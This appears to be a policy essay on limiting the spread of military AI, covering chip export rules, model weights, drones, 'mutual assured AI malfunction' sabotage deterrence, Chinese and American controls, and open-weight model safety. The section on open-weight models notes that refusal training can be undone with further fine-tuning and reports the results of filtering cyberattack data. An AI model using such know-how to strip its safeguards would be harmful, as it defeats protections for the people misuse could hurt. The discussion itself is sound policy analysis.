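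Controls on data-centre chips do not cover the small processors inside weapons. Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone carried an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer that robot builders can buy for a few hundred dollars.

A model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, fit on a few hard drives. A company that keeps its model closed can guard the weights like any other secret, though one theft would be enough to lose control of them.

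Skilled people are harder to hold back. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, describes the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus said it had ended the deal. But engineers keep what they know even when a state blocks a sale. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs home from a job in the Netherlands, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Paying experts to stay may work better than forbidding them to leave. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments and Japan funded civilian research for its weapons scientists.

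Targeting software is easy to copy but of little use without fresh data, so a supplier can often limit its use by withholding a service it depends on. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and Ukrainian forces lost some of their ability to find distant targets. That September Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services, after reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls there. A cut-off is weaker when the customer has another supplier, and the unit had reportedly begun moving the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

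Drones are the hardest to control. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Iran gave long-range attack drones to the Houthis in Yemen, who used them against merchant ships, and sold similar ones to Russia, which then built a factory to make its own. Adding some autonomy to a drone costs fairly little. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 a kit. Each kit lets a drone keep following its target after jamming cuts the radio link. A government could ban exports of these kits, but engineers in Ukraine and Russia build their own from ordinary cameras and processors.

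### Would the threat of force work?

*The Age of AI* proposes that the major AI powers act together against "aspiring acquirers" (quoted in Gardels). The powers would presumably start with diplomacy, agreeing on which uses are too destructive to tolerate and cutting off supplies to anyone who pursues them. They would threaten force against those who carried on anyway. Governments have tried both methods to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

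In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Sixty years later nine had them, and 186 countries had promised not to build any, according to *The Path to AI Arms Control*. Treaties and inspections helped, and so did American pressure on allies. Washington stopped South Korea's programme in the 1970s and Taiwan's in the 1980s, partly because both countries depended on American protection. Many other states never wanted the bomb, so non-proliferation policy explains only part of the difference.

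Nuclear controls did not stop states that felt threatened and were willing to accept the consequences. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI also has many peaceful uses, so states could divert civilian AI to military use in the same way.

Military strikes have usually delayed nuclear programmes, sometimes with serious drawbacks. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Military AI can also be harder to target, because a militia can assemble drones in a garage and download the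 software, whereas a nuclear programme needs a reactor or an enrichment plant.

Missile controls are the closer precedent for drones. In 1987 seven Western powers agreed to restrict exports of missile technology, with the tightest limits on systems that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The agreement, called the Missile Technology Control Regime, helped end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi involvement. The regime did not stop North Korea, which never joined, from selling missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

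The regime's weight limit looks out of date. Iran's Shahed-136 drone can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead weighs only about 50 kilograms, so it falls outside the strictest category. Restraint by one supplier also helped another when the United States refused to sell armed drones to Jordan, which then bought Chinese ones. Any limit on autonomous drones that leaves out China, Turkey or Iran would probably fail in the same way.

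### Could rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage?

Schmidt has since helped extend the idea of using force from small acquirers to the great powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain lasting dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

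Sabotage could start with spying and covert tampering, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, a rival might openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states already have these options and should make the threat of sabotage more stable. They want governments to tell each other how they would escalate and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

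The scheme assumes that advanced AI could give one state decisive power, that rivals would detect an attempt to build it in time and could disrupt it, and that the sabotaged state would not respond with war. An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision to sabotage depends on a state's estimate of the threat. Suppose that permanent inferiority would do a state 100 points of harm, and so would a war. Sabotage stops the other state's project half the time but starts a war 1 time in 10. If *p* is the probability that the project would otherwise bring dominance, sabotage prevents 50*p* points of harm on average and adds 10. It is worthwhile only if *p* is above 20 per cent, and nobody knows how to measure *p*.

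In March 2025, Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued that comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A government knows when nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, but under MAIM it would have to attack another nuclear power because of a forecast about software. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, called this an observability problem. A breakthrough might come from a better algorithm rather than a bigger data centre, and a rival's spies could miss it or report one that had not happened.

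The effects of sabotage may not last either. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A state that expects such attacks also has reason to spread its computing across many sites and hide its progress, which would make rivals' estimates even less accurate.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied later in 2025 that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge. A very large AI project employs many people and uses a lot of equipment, so some information will leak. Governments could also clarify which step is forbidden, for example by naming the point at which AI systems take over AI research with little human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race offers no protection and a treaty would need much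 better verification than anyone has now.

The strongest argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that leaders may consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. It is therefore sensible to put data centres in remote places and discuss red lines, but public threats of sabotage are still a bad idea because they would make accidents more dangerous. If Beijing expected an attack on its AI projects, an American company's AI agent that accidentally accessed a Chinese data centre would look like the start of that attack. MAIM would also do nothing about drones or targeting software, which don't need giant data centres.

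### What controls are in force or proposed?

In late 2026 the United States tightened its controls on chips, while China proposed controls mostly on models and other software. The American rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

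Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which measures how fast chips calculate and how precise the calculations are. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. A data centre of that size is much too small for satellites to pick out reliably, so enforcement depends mainly on operators' records of who their customers are.

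The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (MOFCOM, 2025) has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of restricted ones. The draft amendment that China's commerce ministry announced on 16 October (商务部, 2026) would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. 荣's article gives the thresholds for restricted models.

| | US rule | Chinese draft |
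|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Advanced chips in data centres that serve companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or their subsidiaries | Transfers abroad of technology for AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing |
| Main threshold | Roughly 760 H100 chips' worth of computing power for such customers, at one site or linked sites | For a model, any one of 10²⁶ calculations, 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable |
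| What it leaves open | Smaller amounts of rented computing power | Technology already in the public domain, and use through websites, apps and programming interfaces |
| Status in early December | In force, with comments open until 19 January | Comments closed on 15 November. Exporters must register transfers until a final version takes effect. |

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the American threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. The report relied on unnamed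 sources, and a company has reasons to exaggerate or play down such a loss.

The same American rule formally removed a control on AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the requirement. American companies must still obey sanctions and other export laws, but the United States no longer has a licence requirement specifically for model weights.

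Congress may tighten chip controls further. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to bring remote access to chips under export-control law. According to ABC News, Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking exports. In early December lawmakers were considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defence act, according to The Washington Sun. A president would find it harder to trade away a law than a regulation at a summit.

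The parts of China's draft export controls closest to military AI are the strictest. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says it would also prohibit exports of core technologies for agents that serve national defence. But the article quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese professor, as saying the catalogue stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies, so protecting industry is part of the purpose too.

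Two exemptions for open-source technology weaken the draft as a non-proliferation measure. It does not cover anything developers have already published. For new open-source releases, exporters of restricted technology would get nearly automatic licences, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, which Xinhua published. 荣 concludes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters but that their open versions would escape the controls. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion but is closed, so the exemption would not apply. The draft would therefore require almost no paperwork for the models an armed group could obtain most easily, and the most from companies that disclose the least about their models.

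### Can a developer make an open-weight model safe?

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The best ones, most of them Chinese, are now months rather than years behind the best closed models. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December, passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. Coding scores are a poor measure of how well a model could plan an attack, but they are relevant to cyber operations.

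Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This works fairly well while the company runs the model on its own computers, but someone who has the weights can undo the refusals with a little more training. Moonshot tried a more lasting method with K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

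Filtering might work better for knowledge that is rarer and less connected to ordinary work, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. By contrast, a model that learns to write good software will inevitably learn about many software weaknesses. Users can also restore missing knowledge by training the model on their own documents, though this takes skill and money.

A large model's size offers a little protection against misuse. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A militia is unlikely to own that many, but it could rent them under a false name or use a smaller model. Cloud companies that check their customers can therefore stop some misuse even after the weights are public.

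Developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public, because each copy works without any contact with them. In 2023 Meta gave researchers limited access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies. Licence terms are also hard to enforce on copies the developer doesn't control. The licence for a later Llama model prohibited military use, but researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces still used the model to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot.

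The most useful decisions therefore come before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, which left outsiders 12 days to test the model before anyone could download it. A longer wait would let software companies use the model, or a stronger closed one, to find and fix flaws in their products before the weights are public. Governments could require that wait only for models that do very well on hacking or biological tests, and leave other open models alone. Researchers and poorer countries benefit from open models, and defenders need them.

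### Do controls on a rival ruin cooperation with it?

Export controls can slow a rival's military, but they also give that rival a reason to retaliate. In late 2025 Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and in return Beijing suspended controls on rare earths, metals required for many weapons, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In June 2026 China added ten American firms to its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). A month later it listed 14 European firms in response to EU sanctions, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

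Leaders may also delay a useful control to protect relations with a rival. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. American policy has also changed direction several times. In January Washington stopped presuming it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began reviewing them case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In May it reminded exporters that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad also need licences, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig.

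Relaxing the controls did not produce much goodwill. By May Beijing had held up the H200 purchases, partly because security officials feared dependence on American chips, according to Lizzi Lee in the DigiChina forum. Tightening the controls did not end the talks either. The Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after Washington released the remote-access rule. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule, so Bessent's department is responsible for both the restriction and the AI dialogue. This helps him coordinate the two, but his Chinese counterparts may reasonably wonder whether the next restriction is negotiable.

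The conflict is smaller when both governments fear the same third party. Beijing justified its proposed ban on malicious-code technology partly by warning that "non-state" actors might obtain it, and Bessent has said the bilateral talks covered such groups. Washington and Moscow cooperated against shared threats during the Cold War. Kissinger and Allison recall that each worried about thieves stealing a bomb on the other's territory, so they told each other how they guarded their weapons. In August 1977, the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, and Western pressure stopped the test. South Africa still built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990.

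Washington and Beijing could begin by sharing methods for protecting model weights from theft and warning each other about groups that try to use AI for cyber or biological attacks. They could also agree on tests that a powerful model should pass before anyone publishes its weights. The UN Security Council set a legal precedent in 2004 when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution could cover AI tools built for mass-casualty attacks.

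States are much less likely to agree on drones, because they often arm the groups that use them. Iran supplies the Houthis, and few governments would give up the option to help allied rebels. Other countries might also see joint controls as a way for the United States and China to protect their lead in AI. Non-nuclear states accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and China could make a comparable offer by letting other countries use advanced models through services that the supplier can monitor and shut off. Governments that already resent their dependence on foreign technology would probably want more.
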